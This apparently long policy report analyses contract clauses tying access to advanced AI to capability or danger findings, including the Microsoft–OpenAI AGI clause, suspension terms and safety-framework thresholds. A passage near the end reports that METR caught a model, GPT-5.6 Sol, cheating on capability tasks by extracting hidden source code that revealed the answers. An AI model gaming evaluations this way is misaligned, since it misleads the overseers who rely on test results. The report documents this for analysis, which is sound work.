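# Contract clauses that make access to advanced AI depend on the developer's judgement of danger

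## What a safety-conditioned access clause is and what it is for

In 2019 Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI signed a contract that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology. TechYes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) recounts that Microsoft would have lost those rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quoted this definition when the contract became a trial exhibit. The two companies dropped the arrangement in April 2026.

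An access clause is a contract term that makes a partner's access to an AI system depend on a judgement about that system's capability or danger. The developer is the company that builds the system and grants access, and the partner is the company or public body that receives access. Microsoft's rights depended on capability. In other cases the developer is worried about danger, for instance that a model could help its users break into computer networks. In both cases the clause is meant to let the developer stop providing access without breaking the contract. A supplier who has promised five years of service and stops after two has broken the contract, unless the contract allowed for stopping.

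An access clause has four parts. The trigger is the event or finding that activates the clause. The decision-maker is whoever makes the determination, the formal decision that the trigger has occurred. The standard of judgement sets how much discretion the decision-maker has. The clause may require the decision-maker to be right, to have reasonable grounds, or only to believe sincerely that the trigger has occurred. The consequence is what the partner loses and for how long.

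All four appear in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), a since-replaced standard contract for business customers of the company, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic could suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that, among other things, the customer was attacking its services or breaching its usage policy. Those events are the trigger, Anthropic is the decision-maker, reasonable belief is the standard, and the consequence is a suspension for which Anthropic owes the customer nothing. Because the standard is reasonable belief, a customer disputing a suspension would have to argue that Anthropic had no reasonable grounds for thinking an attack took place, not just that there was no attack. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps copies of companies' terms, has a June 2025 version with nearly the same wording.

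### Licence, weights and hosted access

What a developer can take back depends on the kind of access it gave. An intellectual property licence gives a partner permission to use things the law protects, such as code, patents and confidential methods. When the licence ends, the partner loses that permission, but its engineers still have whatever they copied or learned. The parties can also split up a licence. According to Lockwood's summary, the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in October 2025 set a separate end date for the rights to confidential development methods.

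Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. If a developer has delivered the weights, an access clause can require the partner to delete them, but the developer has to trust the partner to do so. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) similarly require customers to permanently delete every copy of software installed on their own machines at termination.

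With hosted access, the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls. The partner sends requests and gets answers but never receives the weights, so whoever controls the servers can end the partner's access. Sekulich (2026), in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns*, reported that Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers in June 2026, days after Fable 5's public release. The US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, so the episode does not test an access clause, but it does show that a developer can withdraw hosted access quickly.

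A developer may be unable to cut off a customer's access without help from the cloud company that hosts its model. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Amazon and Google host and manage the Claude models they sell through their own cloud platforms, and Anthropic has no technical means of seeing into a customer's instance there. Contracts also don't bind a thief who copies a model's weights. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had disclosed in its stock-market filing that it delayed training a new base model to strengthen its safeguards against such theft.

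A developer needs both the contractual right to cut off access and the practical ability to do it. If it hosts the model itself, it can cut off access at any time, but doing so without a contractual right may leave it owing its partner damages. An access clause gives the developer that right, though the right is much less useful once the partner has the weights on its own machines.

### A dangerous system or a misbehaving customer

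A developer may want to cut off a customer who has misused a model. It may also want to withdraw a model that is too dangerous in almost anyone's hands, even if no customer has done anything wrong. Contracts written to deal with misuse can easily fail to cover the second case, and the published terms of the two companies show how.

The services agreement that OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025 allowed it to limit or suspend access when necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". The agreement defines that phrase in terms of "use of the Services by Customer or a Customer End User" and the harm such use could cause. Suppose OpenAI's own testers find that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, but no customer has tried to use it that way. The definition fits this situation badly, because there is no particular use to point to. OpenAI could reply that any use of such a model might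 reasonably result in harm, and an arbitrator might agree.

OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* fitted the description of a safety-conditioned access clause better. They let OpenAI suspend access or end the agreement "to prevent a security risk or other credible risk of harm", regardless of what the customer had done. The later definition is therefore narrower on the point that matters for a dangerous model. OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 text with a version effective from 1 January 2026, which ConductAtlas (2026) tracks.

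Anthropic's 2024 wording had a similar gap. It listed "a risk to or attack on" the services as a ground for suspension, which covers threats such as a hacker trying to get in but not a model that endangers outsiders. No other ground on the list plainly covered such a model, unless supplying it had become illegal or much more expensive.

Anthropic's supplementary terms include a condition that depends on which model the customer uses. Anthropic may designate certain models as "Covered Models", and every customer who uses one accepts that Anthropic may retain and review the inputs and outputs for safety, even if it had earlier promised that customer not to keep them. This applies even to customers who have done nothing wrong. They keep their access but lose some confidentiality. The terms give no criterion for designating a model.

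Developers also have broader rights to withdraw or change access. Anthropic could end its 2024 contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI kept a right to update its services, and a customer who lost important functions as a result could leave. With a small customer on standard terms, these rights may let a developer do most of what an access clause would allow, though more slowly. A partner that has committed billions over several years is unlikely to accept them, so a specific clause on dangerous systems is useful in that partner's contract.

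### The three forms in use

The Microsoft–OpenAI contract is an example of a partnership licence that excludes systems above an agreed level. Two companies negotiate each such licence individually, and the partner has rights to everything the developer builds up to that level. Those rights can end even if neither company has done anything wrong.

Service terms that reserve a right to suspend access are standard texts offered to all business customers. Suspension under them is usually meant to be short. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI agreed to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer, keep the suspension narrow, and help restore access promptly once the customer had "resolved the condition requiring suspension". That last commitment again assumes that the customer caused the problem, since a customer cannot resolve a danger that lies in someone else's model.

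In a restricted-release programme, customers have no access by default. The developer gives a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to customers it has selected and vetted. Anthropic's terms provide for such programmes and let the company suspend or discontinue one, or remove a single participant, with whatever notice the programme's rules require. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws. Anthropic confined it to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain critical software, as Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* described. This form is the easiest for the developer to enforce because it takes nothing away from people who already depend on the model.

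### What the clauses are for

Access clauses have three purposes: to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, to keep one company from controlling very powerful AI, and to gain time for safeguards. A clause may serve one of these purposes and work against another.

Shevlane (2022) made an early case for the first in *Structured Access*. He starts from the premise that a trained model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Developers worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thinks that question has no good answer for technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information enables only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft thought often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code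 needed to produce text, so users could either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and get everything. The owner of information also cannot take it back after sharing it, and recipients can pass it on.

Shevlane's alternative is to let people use an AI system without giving them the information behind it, which takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through the model's design or procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get round the use controls. Both are far easier to maintain when the model runs in the cloud, where the developer can monitor use, block people who break the rules, change the rules, and revoke a capability that turns out to be unsafe. His main example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, which allowed some uses, banned others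 such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

Shevlane acknowledges that controlling a model on a user's own hardware is "an uphill struggle", and that some products, such as self-driving cars, cannot rely on a constant connection to a server. Users of a hosted model may still train an imitation on its outputs, though limits on the number of queries can hinder this. He does not examine the law, except to say that licences could work in tandem with the technical methods. He therefore leaves open what happens when the user is a large company with a signed contract and the developer wants to revoke something the company has paid for.

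The limit he discusses at most length is that structured access centralises power in developers, who have a commercial interest in the decisions they make. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that open publication spreads power less than people suppose, because someone who downloads a model is free to use it but gains no say over how others use it. The second answer seems right, but it is no reason to trust the developer. The first depends on institutions that a private contract does not create.

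A licence that stops at AGI keeps the partner from holding rights to the most powerful system but leaves that system with the developer, so whether control ends up less concentrated depends on who governs the developer and what else it has promised. Restricted release also raises concerns about concentration. The magazine Reason called the group with access to Mythos Preview "a cartel" and thought there were strong grounds to fear that big companies would use the language of safety to exclude smaller ones, although it preferred the arrangement, for a time, to waiting for legislators and regulators. A clause that limits misuse by keeping the number of users small can also concentrate control among them.

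The third function, gaining time, is more modest. Anthropic's stated aim with Mythos Preview was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributed the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent potential misuse. A developer can delay a new model at its own expense if it has promised it to nobody, but it needs a clause to delay lawfully once it has promised the model to a partner.

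The purpose also affects how long a restriction should last. If the aim is to gain time to prepare safeguards, the restriction should end when they are ready, and the contract should include a way to tell when they are. A restriction meant to prevent misuse should last as long as the model is dangerous and criminals cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. If the aim is to keep a partner from controlling AGI, the restriction has no obvious end date.

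### An invented agreement

The rest of this report uses an invented agreement as its worked example. Developer D gives cloud company P hosted access to its models for five years, but never gives P the weights. P may resell that access to its own customers. P pays D $4 billion a year, which is $20 billion over the contract's term, or about $11 million a day.

Suppose in the second year of the invented agreement, D's own tests indicate that one of its models can find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little expert help. None of P's customers has misused the model. If the contract has no access clause, D must either keep supplying the model or risk a claim from the partner that pays it $4 billion a year. A suspension right copied from terms about customer misuse would help D little, since there is no misuse to cite.

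D's lawyers would therefore like a single sentence allowing D to withhold any model that D considers too dangerous. P's lawyers would object that D could then withhold its best model to sell it directly or to favour one of P's rivals, and claim that safety was the reason. P has also resold the model to its own customers, who will expect it to keep working.

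## A worked case: the Microsoft–OpenAI clause on AGI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's founders discussed a rule for dangerous technology four years before the company signed its 2019 contract with Microsoft. Their emails and the contract became public as exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of the founders, accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's non-profit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. The trial opened in California on 27 April 2026, and *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits daily.

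### The "second key" of 2015

In October 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that the two of them start a safety board and perhaps add three more members over the following year. He called it the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The idea seems to have been that a group separate from a system's builders would also have to agree to its release.

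A month later Altman had a more formal legal plan. The new non-profit's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board. Musk disagreed with the proposed corporate structure, which tied the laboratory to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. The part of his reply that The Verge quotes contains no objection to the consent rule.

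The rule would have bound the laboratory's own staff. No partner had paid for access, so nobody stood to lose anything under it. Danger would have triggered the rule, and the word "potentially" meant that the board would not have had to wait for proof. A narrow program that designed viruses would have needed consent even though it lacked general intelligence, and a harmless program might not have needed it even if it did most office work.

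In June 2015 Altman also proposed that the researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, which he said "should eliminate some of the conflict" of interest. It is unclear whether OpenAI adopted the consent rule. Its articles of incorporation, filed that December, committed it to public benefit and ruled out private gain, but The Verge's list of exhibits up to 1 May 2026 includes no bylaws that contain the rule.

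### The 2019 contract

By 2017 the founders were arguing more about who would control AGI than about what to release. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that the company structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that defined AGI. In a term sheet that August, OpenAI put the company's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warned investors that it might be difficult to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

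Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Altman said at the time that it was "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely" (Fortune, 2019). However, the licence was limited by the technology's level of capability. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it needed capital, thought that building a product would change its focus, and would therefore "license some of our pre-AGI technologies".

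The contract runs to 36 pages, TechYes reported, and its definition of AGI is almost word for word the Charter's. That wording is clear enough for a statement of principles but hard to apply as a trigger. "Outperforms humans" could mean the average worker or the best specialist. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most occupations or most of the wages people earn, and the answer depends heavily on whether physical work counts. The definition includes no test to settle these questions.

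OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The public accounts do not establish whether the contract required the board to be right or only to believe sincerely that AGI had arrived. The board's position would be much weaker if it had to be right.

According to TechRepublic, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had if AGI was declared, and risked losing only versions developed afterwards. OpenAI would have had trouble taking back the earlier models. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in Microsoft's own products.

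If the contract had also made danger a ground for withholding access, OpenAI could have withheld a system that fell short of AGI but could do serious harm. TechYes's report on the exhibit mentions no such ground, but this is weak evidence because the contract is 36 pages long and news reports concentrated on the definition of AGI. As the companies and the press have described the clause since 2019, AGI is its only trigger. The two companies also ran a joint safety board to review releases, but that was a separate arrangement.

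Microsoft also held rights unrelated to AGI that became important later. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had together contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto. These decisions included mergers, dissolution, payments to partners and changes to OpenAI's structure. GeekWire does not list a declaration of AGI among them, so Microsoft probably could not block one directly.

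### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion test

In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion, and that year the parties added a second test to the clause, which reporters have called "sufficient AGI". The news site The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. Microsoft also had to approve any finding that OpenAI had met this test.

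The figure makes more sense given how OpenAI raised money. Since 2019 its investors had invested in a "capped-profit" company, which could pay them only up to a fixed limit; anything above that went to the non-profit. The caps were generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Setting the test for AGI at the investors' maximum return made it in effect a repayment condition, because Microsoft would lose access to new technology only once OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it owed them.

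The test was about the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI did not need to have earned them already. It would have had to persuade Microsoft of a forecast, and the wording reported by The Information gives no period over which the profits had to arrive. A product that could earn $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in twenty years if nothing went wrong. Microsoft would have had good reason to doubt such a forecast, since accepting it would have meant losing access to later models.

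The profit test and the Charter's definition can also give different results. If several companies built systems that could do most human work, competition might push prices so low that none of them ever made $100 billion. A very good advertising system might make that much without being able to do anything else.

Sources disagree about whether a finding of AGI by OpenAI's board was still enough on its own to limit Microsoft's access after 2023. Two accounts published by WIRED in 2025 appear to differ: in one, the board's finding was sufficient, and in the other, OpenAI also had to meet the profit test. TechRepublic supports the first account, describing a declaration of AGI and a profitability threshold as alternatives. The Information defines AGI entirely by the ability to earn profits, which fits neither account well. The 2019 contract cannot resolve the conflict because it predates the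 profit test, and The Information described the 2023 agreement as undisclosed.

If the board's finding was enough, Microsoft could lose access to every future model by a vote of a board on which it had no seat (and most of whose members left after it dismissed Altman in November 2023). If both conditions applied, OpenAI could not use the clause without Microsoft's consent, and the board's sole authority meant little. Both accounts could also be partly right, for example if the two findings had different consequences, but that is a guess without the 2023 text.

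The contract also barred Microsoft from using the OpenAI research it had licensed to develop AGI on its own. TechRepublic points out that this left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's pace and definitions. Microsoft could also lose access to AGI if OpenAI built it.

### The dispute of 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would end its capped-profit structure. This put the clause under pressure in two ways. The profit test depended on the maximum that capped investors could receive, so removing the cap would have left the test without a clear reference point. The parties would probably have had to rewrite it even if they were happy with the rest of the clause. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered converting OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue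 a public purpose alongside profit.

Microsoft could therefore threaten to refuse approval for the restructuring, and OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. Press reports in 2025 described discussion inside OpenAI of invoking the clause over a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software with little supervision. This would have been hard to justify under the Charter's definition, because writing software is far from being most valuable work. OpenAI could have argued that a program able to write any software could soon automate much other work, but the definition is about what a system does, so a prediction about its successors would not meet it. The idea is more plausible as a bargaining position, since even a weak declaration would have left Microsoft uncertain about its rights for years.

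WIRED also reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper known as "Five Levels", which sorted general AI capabilities into stages, and on concern that it could complicate a declaration of AGI. If OpenAI had published the paper and then declared AGI while its best model stood at the second or third stage, Microsoft could have used the scale from OpenAI's own researchers to dispute the declaration. With no agreed scale, the board would have had more discretion. A developer with this kind of discretion has a reason to avoid precise public statements about what its systems can do, even though other people rely on those statements to judge the risks.

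The Reuters commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that a contractual dispute was almost inevitable because the agreement was opaque and so much money was at stake. The companies settled the matter by negotiation, so no court interpreted the definition of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that the negotiations took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring. In its view, Microsoft had won significant concessions. On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them 45 days to agree final terms.

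### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement on 28 October. Microsoft supported the restructuring and ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The agreement kept the clause on AGI but changed it so that Microsoft would lose much less under it.

OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration, which ended the board's sole authority. The announcement did not name the experts or specify who would choose them, how long they could take, or what standard they would apply. The definition of AGI stayed the same, as the companies confirmed the following February.

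Verification would also no longer cut Microsoft off from new models, because its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. The arrival of AGI would instead end the exclusivity of that licence, revenue sharing between the companies, and the exclusive sale of API access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

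According to the announcement, the research that Microsoft had rights to included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". If OpenAI had trained a model in 2026, judged it too dangerous to release and kept it for internal use, Microsoft would apparently still have had rights to it, because the announced terms contain no exception for models withheld for safety reasons. The full contract may have dealt with this.

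The announced terms do address danger at one point, where they give Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". This could mean that Microsoft had to put safeguards around such a model before using it, or that OpenAI could deliver a restricted version, or nothing at all until suitable safeguards existed. The second reading would make the phrase an access clause triggered by danger, while the first would make it closer to a condition of use. The announcement does not specify who decides what is appropriate. On either reading, the condition applied only after AGI, so it would not have helped OpenAI withhold a less general model that was good at breaking into computer networks, for example.

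The bar on Microsoft's own work also changed, and Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, presumably ceilings on the computing power used to train them. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they did not immediately constrain Microsoft. A limit meant to reduce danger would more naturally become stricter once somebody had built AGI. Because these thresholds ended with a declaration of AGI, they look more like protection for OpenAI's lead in developing it.

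OpenAI also gained the right to publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", which it did not disclose. The criteria may have been meant to prevent the public release of dangerous models, or to stop OpenAI from giving away what Microsoft had paid to license exclusively.

### The two announcements of 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft to make clear that this did not change their relationship. OpenAI wrote in the statement that the October 2025 terms still applied, including Microsoft's exclusive licence. Willison quotes another line from it, which said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

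Two months later, on 27 April 2026, the day *Musk v. Altman* went to trial, the companies changed nearly all of these terms. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft (2026) presented the amendment as a simplification that gave both companies more predictability, and said that Microsoft would remain OpenAI's primary cloud partner.

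The companies announced those terms, and reporters and commentators concluded from them that the clause on AGI had ended. Willison reasoned that payments "independent" of technological progress could not depend on AGI, but hedged his conclusion with "as far as I can tell". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* treats the end of the clause as a fact. The inference is very strong for the payments. It is good for the licence, which has a fixed end date and is no longer exclusive, so AGI cannot end its exclusivity. It is weaker for the research rights, because the terms that Willison quotes cover models and products but not confidential methods. Microsoft's rights to those methods were due to end when the panel verified AGI, so they might still depend on the panel's decision.

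It is also not known whether the guardrails condition is still in force. The licence term that the companies announced in April runs through 2032 and mentions neither safety guardrails nor AGI. The companies may have dropped the condition when they no longer needed to distinguish between models before and after AGI. They may equally have kept it, since a short announcement need not repeat every term that remains in force. If they dropped it, the only words about danger in any announced version of the clause lasted six months.

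The reported reasons for the amendment were commercial. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft was concerned that this could violate the existing contract. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the changes in person. The newsletter Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* inferred that access to other companies' computing power was worth more to OpenAI than "whatever AGI meant". This is a plausible reading, though by April 2026 OpenAI had little left to trade away. It had already given up the strongest part of the clause, the right to keep new models from Microsoft, the previous October.

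The table shows each stage. The 2015 row describes a proposal for OpenAI's own bylaws, which was never part of an agreement with Microsoft.

| Stage | Trigger | Decision-maker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 proposal | Technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity | The laboratory's board | No release without the board's consent |
| 2019 contract | AGI, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses later models and keeps the ones it has |
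| 2023 terms | AGI, "sufficient AGI" (the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits), or both; accounts conflict | OpenAI's board for AGI; Microsoft's approval needed for "sufficient AGI" | Microsoft loses later models |
| October 2025 terms | AGI | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights end (research rights by 2030 at the latest); access to models continues through 2032, with guardrails after AGI |
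| April 2026 amendment | None announced | None announced | Non-exclusive licence through 2032; OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, whatever its technology can do |

### Capability and profit in place of danger

From 2019 the parties judged OpenAI's systems by how capable they were, and from 2023 also by how much money they could make. Neither criterion measures danger. More capable systems may well be more dangerous, so a capability threshold can serve as a rough substitute, but this one was set very high. A model could help an amateur attack a power grid long before it outperformed people at most jobs. Profit is a worse substitute because a dangerous model earns nothing if its developer keeps it off the market, so a more cautious developer stays further from the threshold.

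The clause makes more sense as an answer to the question Brockman and Sutskever raised in 2017 about who would control AGI. In May 2023, Musk wrote that he was worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". A licence that stops at AGI addresses this concern, whether or not the system is dangerous.

If the invented agreement between developer D and cloud company P copied the clause for a different purpose, D could not use the 2019 definition to withhold its model that finds and exploits software flaws, because the model falls well short of AGI. A test of $100 billion in profits would be no better, because before withdrawing the model D would have to show, with P's approval, that it could earn many times what P pays in a year. The guardrails of October 2025 would apply only after AGI. Under the terms announced in April 2026, D would go on supplying the model until the licence ran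 out.

Altman's wording from November 2015 comes closest to covering D's model, though even that is debatable. P's lawyers could argue that flaws in software, however serious, do not threaten the safety of humanity. D's lawyers would point to the word "potentially". That word is so broad that P would be unwise to sign a contract containing it, because almost any advanced model could do great harm in the wrong hands.

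## Choosing the event that triggers the clause

In the hypothetical agreement, developer D needs a trigger that covers its flaw-finding model and that cloud company P would still accept. They could choose a level of general capability, a level of profit, a danger threshold in D's safety framework (its published policy on danger levels and safeguards), a result on an outside body's test, or an incident in which a model causes harm.

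Four criteria help to compare these triggers. A trigger should track danger, because otherwise P may lose harmless models and keep harmful ones. Both companies should be able to observe it, or they will argue about whether it has occurred. It should occur before the harm, while withdrawing the model can still prevent some of it. Neither company should be able to cause or delay it for commercial reasons.

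| Trigger | Does it track danger? | Can both sides observe it? | Does it occur before the harm? | Can either side manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Loosely | Not without an agreed test | Not if the level is as high as AGI | Yes, if the definition is vague |
| Profit | Poorly | Yes, if the partner can audit the accounts | Probably not | Yes, the developer controls prices and launch dates |
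| Danger threshold | Well, for the dangers it covers | The partner may see only the announcement | Usually | Yes, the developer writes and applies it |
| Outside test | Depends on the test | Yes, if the tester can publish | Usually | Less easily, through the version and settings tested |
| Incident | Yes, but only for the models involved | Only if somebody reports it | No | Yes, by concealment |

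Microsoft and OpenAI used general capability and profit as triggers, neither of which would cover D's model. Past profits are easier to check than whether AGI has been achieved, but a developer earns most of them after a model is on sale, when the harm may already have happened.

### Danger thresholds in safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework addresses severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical.

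In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It reaches the lower High threshold by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

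OpenAI sets no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". It runs automated evaluations and fixes in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Its staff compile the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper testing. The finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A partner who saw every score therefore could not be certain whether OpenAI would find a model Critical.

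D and P would also have trouble choosing between the two levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest. If D's models were similar and the contract used High, P could lose nearly everything it had paid for. If the contract used Critical, P's lawyers could argue that D's model does not work "without human intervention" because it needs a little expert help.

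Anthropic's comparable thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can significantly help, for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to produce and use novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

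Anthropic wrote in the policy that it could not yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. It has also relied on comparing new models with older ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests before release, concluded overall that the model did not go beyond the most capable one Anthropic already had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This is a reasonable way to save work, but if Anthropic misjudged the older model, it would repeat the error with the newer one. Some findings are also tentative. An unofficial summary, *CB Threat Models*, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" CB-1. If a contract required a model to have crossed the threshold, the parties would be left arguing over whether "likely" was enough.

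Thresholds like these track danger better than AGI or profit do, because each one describes a particular kind of harm. But they measure what a model could do, and the actual risk also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI announced in the same post that its model GPT-6 Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release (with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber functions). If a Critical finding alone had triggered the clause in P's contract, D could have withdrawn a model from P while preparing to sell it to everyone else.

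D could add a second condition about safeguards, but this would add uncertainty too. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the passages on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is even stronger for a contract, because before paying $20 billion P would want to know how far the safeguards must reduce the risk.

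### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day, it published this conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra "meets" the threshold, and designated it Critical.

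A contract that used "cannot rule out" would have taken effect on 7 August at the latest, and one that required a designation would have taken effect 25 days later. P pays D about $275 million over 25 days, so both companies would care about the wording. The delay also matters for safety because P's customers are already using D's model, whereas Astra was still unreleased that August.

OpenAI had much better evidence by September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, which usually means a model has seen test material in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-day flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended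 browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

The earlier wording, "cannot rule out", is also easier to abuse, because D could meet the trigger by not testing the model. Even if the developer is honest, the wording may cover more and more models. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

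Drafters should not mistake developers' other cautious wordings for findings. "Treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High is a decision about which safeguards to apply, and P could argue that it is not a finding about what the models can do. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described planning "as though each new model could reach" High. If that sort of planning triggered the clause, every new model would trigger it.

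### Results on outside tests

A test by an outside body leaves less to the developer's judgement. A number looks easier to apply than a word such as "hardened", but it depends on choices the contract would have to make in advance.

In June, METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR published three estimates, and a clause with a 40-hour trigger would take effect under some of them but not others.

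| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

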